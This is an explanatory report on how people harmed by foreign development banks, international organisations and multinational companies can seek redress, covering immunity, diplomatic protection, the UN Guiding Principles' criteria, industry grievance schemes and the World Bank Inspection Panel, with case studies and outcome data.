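# How Foreigners Harmed by Powerful Institutions Can Complain and Seek Redress

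## Why people outside an institution need a special way to complain

A complaint mechanism is any standing procedure, in or out of court, through which people can contest an institution's decision or seek a remedy for harm it has done them. The remedy may be money, restored land, a reversed decision, an apology or a change of practice. Citizens in dispute with their own government usually have such procedures and a vote. People who live beside a dam funded by a foreign development bank, or downstream of a multinational's mine, often have neither. They are affected outsiders, people harmed by an institution's decision who are not its citizens, members, shareholders or clients. The World Bank opened an office to hear complaints from such people in 1993, and other lenders followed. A network of these offices now has more than 20 members, according to *Third report on the settlement of disputes*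 (Reinisch, 2025), a study for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law.

A case from Cambodia shows what such a person can face. Human Rights Watch's *Debt Traps* (2025) describes an Indigenous couple in the northeastern province of Ratanakiri, whom it calls Vannak and Sreyleak. In 2023 they borrowed about US$2,500 from Amret, a Cambodian microfinance lender, to invest in their farm. As security they pledged a title to land that overlapped with land their community was applying to register as collective property. Their crops began to fail, and when they fell a few days behind on payments, credit officers came to the house and told them to sell the land. The officers also pressed Sreyleak to put her thumbprint on promises to pay by the next day, written in Khmer, which she cannot read. Her mother, who was ill and lived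 with them, took her own life; Sreyleak believes the visits drove her to it. Amret told Human Rights Watch that it does not tolerate coercive collection and that it could not look into the case without more details.

One of Amret's shareholders is the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank that invests in private companies. Suppose the couple hold the IFC partly responsible for investing in Amret without checking how it treated borrowers. They have no vote at the IFC, because governments own it and the largest shareholders have the most votes. Their contract is with Amret, so it gives them no claim against the IFC. They could sue Amret at home, but Human Rights Watch found that Cambodia largely fails to enforce its laws on lenders, and the central bank did not answer when asked for examples of lenders it had penalised. To sue the IFC, they would need a lawyer in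 Washington and would face the problem of immunity.

### Immunity

Immunity is a legal rule that stops courts from hearing claims against a state or an international organisation. Immunity for organisations is fairly new. The covenant of the League of Nations protected the League's officials and property but did not mention lawsuits. A 1926 agreement with Switzerland first established that nobody could sue the League in Swiss courts without its consent. The UN Charter then gave the United Nations whatever immunities are "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes", and the founders of many later organisations used similar wording.

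Reinisch gives two reasons for the immunity rule. Judges in one country should not be able to obstruct work that many countries have agreed on, and the country that hosts the headquarters could otherwise use its courts to gain more influence than the founding treaty allows. In a brief to an American court, UN lawyers described immunity as the member states' "reciprocal pledge" not to use their courts this way against one another.

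These are respectable reasons, but they concern relations among member states, and part of the burden falls on people who were never party to the pledge. Organisations can also waive their immunity, and they use national courts when it suits them. In 1950 the UN won a case in the United States over lost and damaged cargo. Reinisch takes such cases as a sign that national courts do not always threaten an organisation's independence, though he would keep the immunity and balance it with other ways to get a hearing.

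The International Law Commission has been moving toward that balance. *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) presents draft guidelines under which immunity "is to be respected" and organisations are to provide another appropriate way of settling disputes with private parties, such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal. The drafters kept the wording loose enough to cover an ombudsperson, and they chose the verb "endeavour" to avoid implying that an organisation must actually settle a dispute. If governments and organisations follow this approach, people with complaints will depend heavily on the quality of these alternatives. American courts considered how far the IFC's immunity reaches in a dispute over an Indian power plant, and the UN's immunity decided the litigation over cholera in Haiti. Later sections discuss both cases.

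Companies have no immunity of this kind, but they are protected by being split across countries. The parent company is in one country and the subsidiary that did the damage is in another, and each may say that the claim belongs somewhere else.

### When a government takes up the claim

International law has long allowed a government to take up the claim of a national wronged by a foreign state, a practice called diplomatic protection. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006), the government invokes the other state's responsibility for an injury caused by its wrongful act. The government may protest, ask for an inquiry, negotiate, or go to arbitration or an international court, but it may not use force. Normally the injured person must first have tried the remedies available in the offending state's legal system, and must have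 kept the same nationality from the injury until the government presents the claim.

Diplomatic protection rests on the idea that an injury to a citizen is an injury to the state. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel put it that way in 1758, and in 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a government pressing such a claim "is in reality asserting its own right". The International Law Commission calls this a fiction and an exaggeration. It was useful when individuals had no rights in international law, because it gave their state standing to complain on their behalf. But the claim belongs to the government. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice described the state as "the sole judge" of whether to grant protection, how much, and for how long, and accepted that the decision may depend on politics unrelated to the case. A citizen whose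 government declines has no remedy in international law. The Commission's 2006 articles recommend, but do not require, that states give "due consideration" to acting, especially after a significant injury.

The articles deal with claims against states, but governments have made similar claims against international organisations. Between 1965 and 1967, Belgium, Switzerland, Greece, Luxembourg and Italy each negotiated compensation from the United Nations for citizens harmed by its operation in the Congo. Haiti's government could have tried the same after UN peacekeepers brought cholera to the country in 2010, but did not. Reinisch cites research that attributes this to unstable government and heavy reliance on international aid.

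Two episodes are too few to generalise from, and Reinisch notes that governments seldom bring such claims against organisations at all, but the contrast is what one would expect. Diplomatic protection tends to be least available where people need it most, because a government that depends partly on an institution's money has a reason not to complain. It has a stronger reason if its own officials contributed to the harm. In Ratanakiri, the lenders worked with village chiefs to encourage people to borrow.

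### What accountability consists of

People who set up complaint mechanisms usually say they want accountability, but the word is vague. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, by the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005), defines it in a way that can be checked against cases. Some actors must have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Judging conduct requires knowing about it, so the definition has three parts: a standard, information and a sanction. In Sreyleak's case, the standard might be the IFC's own social policy, the information would be what IFC staff knew about Amret when they invested, and the sanction would be any penalty the IFC faced if it fell short.

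Accountability in this sense always comes after the fact. Grant and Keohane contrast the US president's veto, which stops a law before it takes effect, with impeachment, which punishes an official for something already done. The prospect of punishment may deter harm, but when it doesn't, people can complain only after the harm has happened. That is tolerable when money or land can repair the damage, but much less so when the damage is irreparable.

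Grant and Keohane describe two models of who should hold the powerful to account. Under delegation, the powerful answer to whoever gave them their power. Under participation, they answer to the people their decisions affect. A national election satisfies both, because voters give the government its power and also live under its decisions. Across borders, the people who grant power and the people affected by it are often different. Grant and Keohane see a clear tension between a World Bank that answers to poor people and one that answers to the US Treasury Secretary. They also argue, against many critics of globalisation, that bodies like the World Bank are among the more accountable powers in world politics, because governments sit on their boards and control much of their money. If they are right, the IFC is supervised, and Sreyleak's difficulty is that its supervisors are governments with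 concerns of their own.

Giving affected people a vote would be difficult because it is hard to define who they are. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a say in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. A complaint mechanism avoids most of this difficulty because it has to establish only that a particular decision harmed a particular person. But it offers less than a vote would, since the complainant gets a hearing about a decision that others have already made and has no part in making later ones.

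Grant and Keohane list seven kinds of accountability in world politics, in which superiors, supervising states, funders, courts, markets, peer organisations or public opinion can penalise an institution. A harmed villager may influence some of these but controls none. They found no world "ombudsman", and of the three parts of accountability (standards, information and sanctions), they considered sanctions the weakest, since only the powerful can impose them. For each mechanism in the cases that follow, it therefore matters what standard a complainant can invoke, who can get the facts, and what the institution loses if the complaint succeeds.

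### Mediating, investigating, deciding

Mechanisms differ most in their powers. Some can only mediate, which development banks call dispute resolution. A mediator brings the complainants together with the institution, or more often with the company it financed, and makes no finding of fault. A good mediator can get people money or land without years of argument over who was to blame, but only while both sides are willing to keep negotiating.

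Other offices investigate and then make recommendations. At a development bank, the investigation is usually a compliance review, which examines whether the bank followed its own policies. Many banks also offer mediation. At the World Bank, an investigation can begin only if the parties to a mediation withdraw or fail to agree.

The value of a recommendation depends on who receives it. In 2006, the United Nations mission that administered Kosovo created a Human Rights Advisory Panel to hear people who said the mission had violated their rights. Reinisch reports that the panel received about 530 complaints and issued some 335 opinions that found violations. The head of the mission could decide whether to act on them. In its final report in 2016, the panel wrote that the mission had followed none of its recommendations. The panel had human rights law as its standard and had collected a great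 deal of information, but it could not impose sanctions.

A third group of bodies can make decisions that legally bind the institution. The commission that reviews the files of INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has this power over the personal data that INTERPOL holds. Such bodies are uncommon, and some have been planned but never set up. The UN's model agreement for peacekeeping missions provides for a claims commission with one member from the UN, one from the host country and a chair whom the two appoint jointly, but no peacekeeping mission has ever had one. The UN has sometimes cited the difficulty of identifying a host government. Reinisch also reports a suspicion that the UN prefers to keep control of what it pays. Binding powers also don't help people whose complaints fail the eligibility test, because nobody examines those complaints.

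### Broken rules and permitted harm

A complainant may say that an institution broke its rules, or that its rules allow it to harm them. A mechanism that can deal with the first complaint may be useless for the second. Grant and Keohane make much the same distinction between using power without authority and making decisions that are authorized but unwise or unjust.

Vannak and Sreyleak could make both complaints. The credit officers threatened to report Sreyleak to local officials, which Cambodian law forbids. But neither Cambodian law nor international standards prohibit Indigenous people from pledging their land for a loan, even though they may lose the land they live on. Human Rights Watch argues that where the land is communal, international standards still require the community's free and informed consent. An investigator who relies on written rules can readily condemn the threat but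 would find it much harder to condemn the pledge.

Compliance review checks only whether an institution broke rules, and the institution usually wrote those rules. It may also make the final decision on what they cover. In June 2026 the IFC's board declared that there had been no policy breaches in Cambodian microfinance, although the IFC's own watchdog had found several. Human Rights Watch (2026) considers this decision equivalent to saying that the policy does not protect borrowers at all.

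Outsiders can sometimes punish an institution for harm even when it has broken no rules. When activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, Grant and Keohane note, the company had not necessarily broken any law. The activists appealed to people's sense of fairness and punished Nike by damaging its brand. This works best against a company that has a valuable brand and customers who can buy from someone else.

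### A dominant AI power

An AI hegemon is a state or company whose lead in artificial intelligence lets it impose decisions that others cannot easily resist. Most of the people subject to those decisions would be affected outsiders.

Grant and Keohane's account of great powers, though not about AI, gives reason to doubt that the usual checks protect outsiders. A very strong state does not need other people's money, and few courts can constrain it. When France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq in 2003, the United States proved largely immune from sanctions. Democracy at home does not solve this, since even democratic governments favour their own citizens over foreigners. A company's shareholders may not object either when it profits at the expense of outsiders.

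The authors allow one major exception, the World Trade Organization, where powerful states did accept binding rulings on their own conduct. That exception has weakened since they wrote. By the end of 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the organisation's appeals body that the body could no longer hear cases. But the states did agree to binding rulings and for years mostly complied, so it is not absurd to think a strong power could submit to outside judgment. The question is whether any complaint mechanism, existing or proposed, could restrain an AI hegemon, so that a person it had harmed could hold it to a standard, find out what it had done, and have it penalised.

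## The eight effectiveness criteria in the UN Guiding Principles

The closest thing to an agreed standard for judging complaint mechanisms is a list of eight criteria in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, developed the principles over six years after the UN Secretary-General appointed him in 2005 to study the subject. An earlier UN text, the draft Norms of 2003, had tried to place human rights duties directly on companies. As Thompson (2016) notes in *Determining Criteria to Evaluate Outcomes of Businesses' Provision of Remedy*, Ruggie thought that treating companies and states as equal bearers of duties could weaken the duties of states. In 2008 he instead proposed a framework with three pillars: states protect people from abuse by companies, companies respect human rights, and victims have access to remedy.

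Five pilot projects then examined what makes a company's complaint mechanism work, and Rees's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholder Grievance Mechanisms* (2011) reports the lessons. Backer's *A First Reading of Definitive Text* (2024) says that Ruggie circulated draft principles in November 2010 and a revised text in March 2011. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles that June.

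Under the third pillar, states must take appropriate steps to ensure that people harmed by corporate abuse have access to effective remedy. Courts are the core of this system, and other mechanisms supplement them. Companies that have caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. They should also set up or join a mechanism that affected people can approach directly, and they should not use it to keep anyone out of court.

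The Guiding Principles offer an affected outsider less than they seem to. They create no new obligations in international law. A state's duty to provide remedy covers abuse within its own territory or jurisdiction, so it falls mainly on the government of the place where the harm happened. A company linked to harm only through a business partner, without having contributed to it, need not provide a remedy, and an investor in a lender like Amret would probably describe itself that way. However, the Principles define a complaint broadly. It may rest on law, a promise, custom or a general notion of fairness, so the complainant does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

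A report to the UN Human Rights Council quotes a description of remedies under domestic law as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", so much depends on mechanisms outside the courts. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for making these mechanisms effective. Seven apply to any non-judicial mechanism, and the eighth applies only to those that companies help to run.

### One complaint, eight criteria

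The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) explains how to meet each criterion in *Improving accountability and access to remedy* (2020) and, more briefly, in a 2021 summary. An invented complaint illustrates the criteria. Amina fishes a river downstream from a foreign-owned dye works. Waste from the works has killed most of the fish, so she and forty other households go to the company's complaints office.

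A mechanism is *legitimate* if the people who might use it trust it and it is accountable for handling cases fairly. Trust is hard to audit, so OHCHR suggests looking for signs of independence, such as control over the budget, open recruitment and the power to decide which complaints to accept. Amina's office has all three. The test is whether the company could interfere with a case against it.

An *accessible* mechanism is one that people know about and can use despite distance, cost, illiteracy, language or fear of reprisal. It should be free and should not require anyone to give up the right to seek redress elsewhere. Amina hears of the office at a village meeting, dictates her complaint in her own language and asks the staff to keep her name confidential. A good test of accessibility is whether someone who is poor, frightened and unable to read, as Sreyleak was unable to read the promises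 she put her thumbprint on, could find the office and use it.

To be *predictable*, a mechanism needs a clear procedure with a rough timetable for each stage, and it must tell complainants plainly what outcomes are possible and how they will be monitored. The office gives Amina a leaflet with dates and tells her in it that it can recommend compensation but cannot make the company pay. This admission counts in the office's favour because OHCHR advises mechanisms not to overpromise. One test of predictability is whether a complainant can learn on the first day what will happen, by when, and the most she could get.

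Companies usually have the engineers, the lawyers and the test results. An *equitable* mechanism gives complainants reasonable access to information, advice and expertise, and lets them comment on the evidence before anyone decides. For example, the office gives the households the discharge records and pays for a chemist they choose, so that they can check the company's evidence.

A *transparent* mechanism keeps the parties informed and publishes enough about its performance for outsiders to judge it. For example, the office tells Amina every month where her case stands, and each year it publishes the number of complaints received, rejected and completed, along with the results.

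*Rights-compatible* means that outcomes and remedies accord with internationally recognised human rights. When talks with the company stall, the office passes Amina's case to an independent panel. The panel finds in favour of the households and recommends a treatment plant and compensation for two lost seasons. A lenient assessor would judge the criterion met based on the panel's terms, while a strict one would wait to see what the households actually received.

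A mechanism is *a source of continuous learning* if the institution looks for patterns in complaints and uses them to prevent further harm. It fails this criterion if no complaint has ever changed how the institution works. For example, the office notices similar complaints at two other plants, and the company changes how it stores waste there.

The last criterion applies to company-level mechanisms, which should be *based on engagement and dialogue*. The company should consult likely users about the mechanism's design and try to resolve complaints by agreement. A company cannot fairly judge complaints against itself, so an independent third party should make any ruling. Amina's neighbours commented on the plans before the office opened, and the panel is independent. Users can ask whether someone other than the company decides if the talks fail.

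Eight months later the company sells the dye works. The new owner has no agreement with the panel and ignores its recommendations. Amina has received a free, careful hearing and a reasoned decision in her own language, but no compensation, and the waste still runs into the river. The handling of her complaint would score well on seven of the eight criteria, and on all eight with a lenient assessor.

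### Process and outcome

A process measure describes how a mechanism handled a complaint, such as whether it provided an interpreter, how long it took and whether it gave reasons. An outcome measure describes what changed for the complainant, such as money received, land returned or water cleaned. A ruling in Amina's favour is not an outcome in this sense, because it records only what the panel thought should happen; a closed file is even less informative. Oxfam argues that a narrow focus on metrics and case closure overlooks whether remedies are fair and timely.

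The main criticism of Principle 31 is that it consists almost entirely of process measures. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights accepts part of this criticism. Its *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2017) observes that the Principles never explain what an effective remedy is, and that an effective process may not produce one. The group wants an effective remedy "in practice at the end of the process", judged partly from the perspective of the people harmed, but cautions that people who face many obstacles may come to expect very little.

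The eight criteria cover two of Grant and Keohane's three parts of accountability. Most of the criteria deal with information, and rights-compatibility supplies a standard. None requires the third part, the power to penalize an institution that ignores the mechanism.

Defenders of the criteria can answer that the text does cover outcomes. Rights-compatibility is about outcomes by definition, and the commentary on Principle 25 describes remedies as aiming to "counteract or make good" the harm. But this is hard to turn into a test. Thompson points out, among other problems, that human rights standards are objective, unlike the parties' preferences. If Amina's neighbours would rather have cash now than a treatment plant in three years, a mechanism that respects their choice may leave the river polluted.

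In 2014 OHCHR launched the Accountability and Remedy Project, which examined courts first, then non-judicial state bodies, and finally the private mechanisms of companies, industry schemes and development banks. For the last phase it held more than 100 interviews and reviewed over 200 reports and other papers. OHCHR concluded that few of these mechanisms were fulfilling their role and that the remedies were "usually partial at best", often because of narrow mandates or small budgets.

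The later guidance is more demanding than Principle 31. Remedies should be adequate, effective and prompt. The mechanism should ask the people affected whether a remedy worked, correct it if it did not, and have arrangements for dealing with non-compliance. This meets much of the criticism on paper, but those arrangements may be enforcement by a body that can compel compliance, referral to another mechanism, or only monitoring. Amina's office could satisfy the guidance by sending an inspector each quarter, even if the inspector recorded the same discharge every time.

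### Scoring real mechanisms

The most thorough attempt to compare a mechanism's procedural score with its results concerns the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), an association of growers, traders, manufacturers, banks and campaign groups that certifies palm oil. In 2013 its members resolved to align its complaint mechanism with Principle 31. Wielga and Harrison (2020), in *Assessing the effectiveness of non-state based grievance mechanisms*, compared it with other industry schemes in a database of 45. The RSPO's mechanism was one of four that published the number and status of complaints, individual decisions and an analysis of them, and one of three that offered complainants both translation and an advocate or similar help.

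They then traced the 39 human rights complaints that the Roundtable had resolved by February 2020. They counted a remedy as effective only if the violation stopped and the complainants regained their rights or received adequate reparation. The complaints panel ruled for the complainants in 10 cases and did not in 18, while the other 11 ended in confidential settlements. In six of the 10 wins, the company quit the Roundtable, sold the plantation to a non-member or had its membership suspended, and the complainants got nothing. In three more, they were still waiting for a remedy. An Indigenous community in Sumatra had won a ruling over land that a palm oil company had absorbed into its plantation, but the company still held the land more than two years after dropping its appeal.

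Only one remedy was known to have been delivered, though some of the settlements may also have brought benefits. That is very few for a mechanism with such good procedures. In Liberia, a company stopped its plantation at the edge of a community's land. The researchers visited the area four times and found that the community still held the land, but that the company had retaliated against some of the complainants. The panel could order a company to act or to stop, but it could not award money, and its harshest penalty was loss of certification. Losing certification is a real sanction, but it does nothing for the complainant, and several companies chose to leave rather than comply.

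Forest Peoples Programme's *Non-judicial grievance mechanisms* was more critical, finding the Roundtable and four other complaint procedures far from meeting the Principles. The group has supported complainants at the Roundtable, so it is not a detached observer. The two assessments are compatible, since Wielga and Harrison compared the Roundtable with other schemes, most of which do badly. Their case shows that a mechanism can have better procedures than nearly all its peers and still deliver almost nothing. It does not show what would happen if a mechanism fully met all eight criteria.

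*Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Harrison and Wielga, 2023) extended the work to 26 industry mechanisms. Twenty published nothing about their cases. The other six had very different records.

| Mechanism | Industry | Whom complaints target | Complaints | Decided cases with a substantial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Clothing | Members' suppliers | 2,034 | 58% |
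| Fair Wear Foundation | Clothing | Members' suppliers | 432 | 56% |
| Fair Labor Association | Clothing | Members' suppliers | 66 | 41% |
| RSPO | Palm oil | Members | 39 | One case |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Forestry | Members | 8 | None |
| Bonsucro | Sugar | Members | 1 | None |

The percentages call for some caution. Workers' names were confidential, so for the Accord and Fair Wear the researchers had to rely on the mechanisms' own records. More than half the complaints to the Accord fell outside its remit and do not count as decided. Even so, the contrast with the other three is large, and Principle 31 does not explain it, since Fair Wear, the RSPO and Bonsucro all say they have aligned themselves with its criteria but sit at opposite ends of the table.

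Harrison and Wielga attribute the difference to leverage. A clothing factory depends on orders from the brands that belong to the scheme, so it has reason to listen when they press it to rehire someone. A palm oil company, by contrast, is itself a member of its scheme and can resign. But the clothing schemes overlook the abuses caused by the brands' own demands for low prices and fast delivery. The researchers add that no official body checks schemes' claims to align with the criteria, and that weak mechanisms sometimes use the criteria to look respectable.

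Good procedure still matters. The Accord handed out booklets with its telephone number at workers' meetings, and Fair Wear posted its complaint handlers' numbers in factories. Both received far more complaints than the other mechanisms. Bonsucro had considered only one complaint in almost a decade. After reforming its mechanism, it funded an outside body to decide just three a year for an industry that employs millions, a limit that a serious test of accessibility would have caught.

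Outcomes are harder to score than critics of Principle 31 sometimes imply. In 2013 the Fair Labor Association took up the case of six workers at a factory in the Dominican Republic who had lost their jobs for trying to form a union. The factory rehired them, and in 2014 a labour rights group confirmed that it had done most of what it had promised. Within a year the union filed a second complaint about the factory's hostility, and the dispute went on for years. The verdict on the first complaint therefore depends on when it is made. Harrison and Wielga had this problem so often that they stopped judging which remedies were "effective" and instead recorded whether complainants had gained something of value.

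They also asked complainants whether they would use the Association's mechanism again. The overwhelming answer was yes, even from people unhappy with the result. Some of them came from countries such as Turkey and India, where unions said that courts and labour ministries were unreceptive. Their answer may reflect real help or the low expectations that the UN Working Group warned about.

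## The World Bank Inspection Panel

The Inspection Panel hears complaints about projects that the World Bank finances through governments, such as roads, dams and power lines. The IFC has a separate watchdog. The Bank's board appoints the Panel's three members for a single five-year term, and they may not work for the Bank afterwards. By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints from 56 countries.

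### From the Narmada dam to the US Congress

The Panel grew out of a dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river. In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India US$450 million for the project, whose reservoir would force more than 100,000 people from their homes. A protest movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Campaign), fought the project for years. In 1991 the Bank commissioned an independent review under Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. Morse's team reported in June 1992 that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to "step back" from the project. The Bank's board continued the loan with conditions, and in March 1993 India gave up the rest of the money.

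The Bank's staff had lent the money without applying its existing rules on resettlement. The villagers could document this but could not penalise the Bank, while the US Congress could withhold American contributions. Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for those contributions, held hearings on harmful projects and made new money for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries conditional on an independent complaints body. The board created the Panel that September.

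Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the Panel. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer, a campaigner at the German group Urgewald who wrote a doctorate on the Panel, calls it a concession extracted from the Bank by harmed communities. The political scientist Susan Park gives more weight to the United States, arguing in *The Good Hegemon* (2022) that it used its power as a leading shareholder to impose accountability on the World Bank and then on the regional development banks. The principle was that people harmed by a bank's projects should be able to seek recourse from the bank.

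The two accounts are compatible, since campaigners supplied the evidence and Congress supplied the threat of a penalty. Park's account better explains why one bank after another set up a similar office. It also shows how unusual the conditions were. A dominant state made institutions that it helped to fund accountable to outsiders. It gave up little by doing so, and the Panel could not review that state's own decisions abroad.

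### How a complaint proceeds

Any two affected people in the country where a project is located can complain, or a local representative can do it for them. The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (November 2025) let them file from before the Bank approves the project until 15 months after the loan closes. For projects the board approved before September 2020, the loan must still be open and less than 95% paid out.

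Complainants can write in their own language, in any format, and ask the Panel to keep their names confidential. They must describe the harm and what they think the Bank did or failed to do, but they do not have to cite a policy. They must also show that they, or someone else, raised the problem with Bank staff first. The Panel does not take complaints about procurement.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
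|---|---|---|
| Registering the complaint | Panel | 15 business days |
| Responding to it | Bank management | 21 business days |
| Checking eligibility and recommending whether to investigate | Panel | 21 business days |
| Authorising an investigation | Board | 10 business days, unless a director asks for a discussion |
| Choosing whether to mediate | Complainants and borrower | 30 business days |
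| Publishing an investigation plan | Panel | 6 weeks |
| Investigating | Panel | 6 months, as a target |
| Proposing an action plan | Bank management | 6 weeks |

If each stage takes all the time allowed and the parties do not mediate, complainants wait about 13 months for a proposed action plan.

The Panel has the most discretion when it decides whether to recommend an investigation. A complaint can meet all six technical criteria and still fail, because the Panel also considers whether the project plausibly caused the harm, whether the harm is serious, and whether management has already offered adequate remedies. This encourages management to offer remedies early, but a case can then end with a promised remedy and no investigation. In Devex's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* (2026), the Bank Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, cites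 a case from Ecuador as an example of narrow entry rules. The Panel declined to investigate a census project that, according to the group, had stripped Afro-Ecuadorian and Indigenous people of social benefits.

If the Panel recommends an investigation, the board must authorise it without judging the complaint's merits, though directors may discuss whether the complaint meets the technical criteria. Without that rule, a borrowing government could lobby the directors to stop an inquiry before it began.

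Investigators read the Bank's files, interview its staff and visit the site. They examine only the Bank's conduct and make no findings against the borrower. They cannot halt construction, but they can warn the board if they see a danger of imminent or irreversible harm.

Complainants have much less influence once the investigation is over. To see the findings before the board meets, they must sign a confidentiality agreement. They may then read the full report for two consecutive working days in the Bank's country office, without copying or photographing it. Management, whose failures the report describes, writes the action plan. It has to consult the complainants, but it needs the borrower's agreement for every step that requires the borrower's cooperation, probably including steps on land, housing and compensation. The Panel can tell the board that the consultation was inadequate, and the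 board then decides whether to approve the plan.

Management also monitors its own plan. Since 2020 the board has been able to order a separate check by the Panel or the Bank's internal auditors. To decide whether to recommend one, the Panel answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether people need urgent redress and whether complainants risk retaliation. Six or more yes answers point to a site visit, three to five to a review of documents, and two or fewer to no check. The check covers only the actions the Bank promised. The Procedures describe it as a tool for "avoiding reputational risks", which suggests that it is meant to benefit the Bank at least as much as the complainants.

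The Panel therefore has a clear standard in the Bank's policies and unusually good access to information. But it cannot impose a remedy or penalise anyone for failing to deliver one.

### The Dispute Resolution Service

Until 2020 complainants at the World Bank could get an investigation but not mediation. The board then added a Dispute Resolution Service, and in 2025 it made the Service a separate office that reports directly to the board. Complainants must first file with the Panel, and the Service offers mediation only after the board has authorised an investigation.

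If the complainants and the borrower both agree to talks, the Panel suspends its work. A signed agreement closes the case, except for any eligible issues it leaves out, which return to the Panel. If the talks fail, the Panel investigates, but it may not use anything the parties disclosed in them.

The mediation is between the complainants and the borrower, so people who settle give up a public finding on whether the Bank broke its rules. The borrower also has less reason than the Bank to fear such a finding, because the Panel will not investigate the borrower. Some borrowers still settle. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) lists two mediated cases that had reached the monitoring stage, one over urban infrastructure in Kampala and the other over the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon.

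### Uganda: a cancelled loan and new rules

The Panel's best-known success concerns a Bank-financed upgrade of 66 kilometres of road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal in western Uganda. A Chinese contractor had brought in a large male workforce. People from two communities along the route filed complaints in 2014 and 2015 about dust, accidents, unpaid compensation for land and, most seriously, sexual abuse. They said road workers had got schoolgirls pregnant and harassed women employed on the site.

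Before the Panel had finished, the Bank suspended payments for the road in October 2015 and cancelled its funding that December, citing the contractor's breaches and the allegations of abuse. The Panel continued because it was examining the Bank's own conduct, and it reported in August 2016. It found that Bank staff had not properly assessed how an influx of workers would affect poor rural communities, and had supervised the project too weakly to notice the harm or respond to it quickly. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, publicly accepted that the Bank had failed.

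An emergency child protection programme provided most of the remedy, offering girls in the affected communities counselling, health care and help with schooling. Cancellation may have punished the government and the contractor, but by itself it did not help girls who already had children, and the Bank lost much of its influence over the site.

The largest effects were on later projects, as residents of two communities helped change the rules for construction sites in dozens of countries. The Bank set up a task force on gender-based violence, which recommended clearer guidance and protocols for reporting incidents, as well as an independent review after four years, according to HR Asia's *Task force recommends steps to tackle gender based violence*. The Bank later added codes of conduct to its construction contracts, and since 2021 it has been able to bar contractors from its projects for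 two years if they fail to meet their obligations on sexual abuse.

### Findings without redress

In January 2023 the Panel registered a complaint about a road between San Ignacio and San José, in Bolivia's eastern department of Santa Cruz. It investigated and found that management's failure to follow Bank policy had harmed local people. The Bank Information Center says that the communities still report no redress. Some may yet come, because the task force says management was still carrying out its action plan in March 2026, more than three years after the complaint was registered.

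Even a completed plan can leave complainants dissatisfied. In Kenya, the Bank and the European Investment Bank financed the Olkaria geothermal project, which displaced a Maasai community. The Panel confirmed several failings in the resettlement, and the community also went through mediation with both banks. Management later declared every action in its management action plan (MAP) complete and described other promises by the Kenyan power company as "beyond the MAP and the Bank's oversight". Management had arranged five extra houses for families left out of the original resettlement. Residents told researchers from Accountability Counsel, an American group that supports complainants, that 14 families needed homes and that the new houses were inadequate.

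The Panel upheld both complaints, as it did in Uganda. But the Ugandan allegations were shocking enough to embarrass the Bank's president and justify cancelling the project. Poor housing for a few resettled families creates much less pressure, and under the Panel's rules, management decides when the work is done.

### How often complaints lead to a remedy

The Olkaria interviews come from the largest study of results at these mechanisms, Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025). The study reviewed all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms through 2022 and included 45 interviews about 25 of them. It also recorded whether each commitment found in public documents had been completed. A commitment was an explicit promise by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent harm.

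| | At least one commitment | At least one completed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Closed complaints | 15% | 10% |
| Eligible complaints | 46% | 31% |

The top row covers all closed cases, including those the mechanism rejected at the start. It comes closest to the odds facing a villager about to file, but it counts complaints about projects the bank never financed as failures, even though no mechanism could have helped with them. The bottom row covers only complaints that passed the entry test, so it is a fairer measure of what mechanisms do with the cases they accept. But a mechanism could improve this score by rejecting difficult cases. More than 80% of complaints that completed an investigation or mediation produced at least one commitment, so most complaints fail before that point.

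The 31% figure is less certain than the others, because elsewhere the study reports a completed commitment in 193 of 448 eligible complaints, or 43%. That count includes complaints the mechanisms later merged. By either figure, most eligible complaints had no completed commitment on record.

The study defines remedy broadly, as whatever the community believes is needed to repair the harm, but its count is narrower. It counts a revised staff manual and a new house as one commitment each. The most common type of completed commitment was a change in a bank's internal processes, with 109 examples, compared with 35 for cash payments, eight for land, five for housing and four for apologies. A complaint in the 31% may therefore have brought the complainants nothing they could use.

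The type of procedure strongly affects which remedies are promised. Investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change bank processes, while mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash and nine of the 11 promises of housing. For most of its history the Panel could only investigate, so its cases have tended to lead to reform of the Bank more than to cash or housing.

The study found that 284 of the 412 commitments from the Panel's cases, or 69%, were complete, compared with 51% across all mechanisms. But the evidence comes mostly from management's own reports, as at Olkaria. In Nepal, where the Bank financed a power line, a villager told the researchers that one person had received 20,000 rupees while the records showed two million. This is a single allegation, but a check of documents alone could easily miss such a discrepancy.

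The interviews are less representative than the complaint data. Advocacy groups arranged access to many of the communities, so people who complained alone are largely missing, and the researchers left out some of the most traumatised. Retaliation, violence or threats came up in 84% of the cases discussed. Intervention by a bank sometimes helped. For example, intimidation over the Bujagali dam in Uganda stopped when the World Bank sent its client a strongly worded letter.

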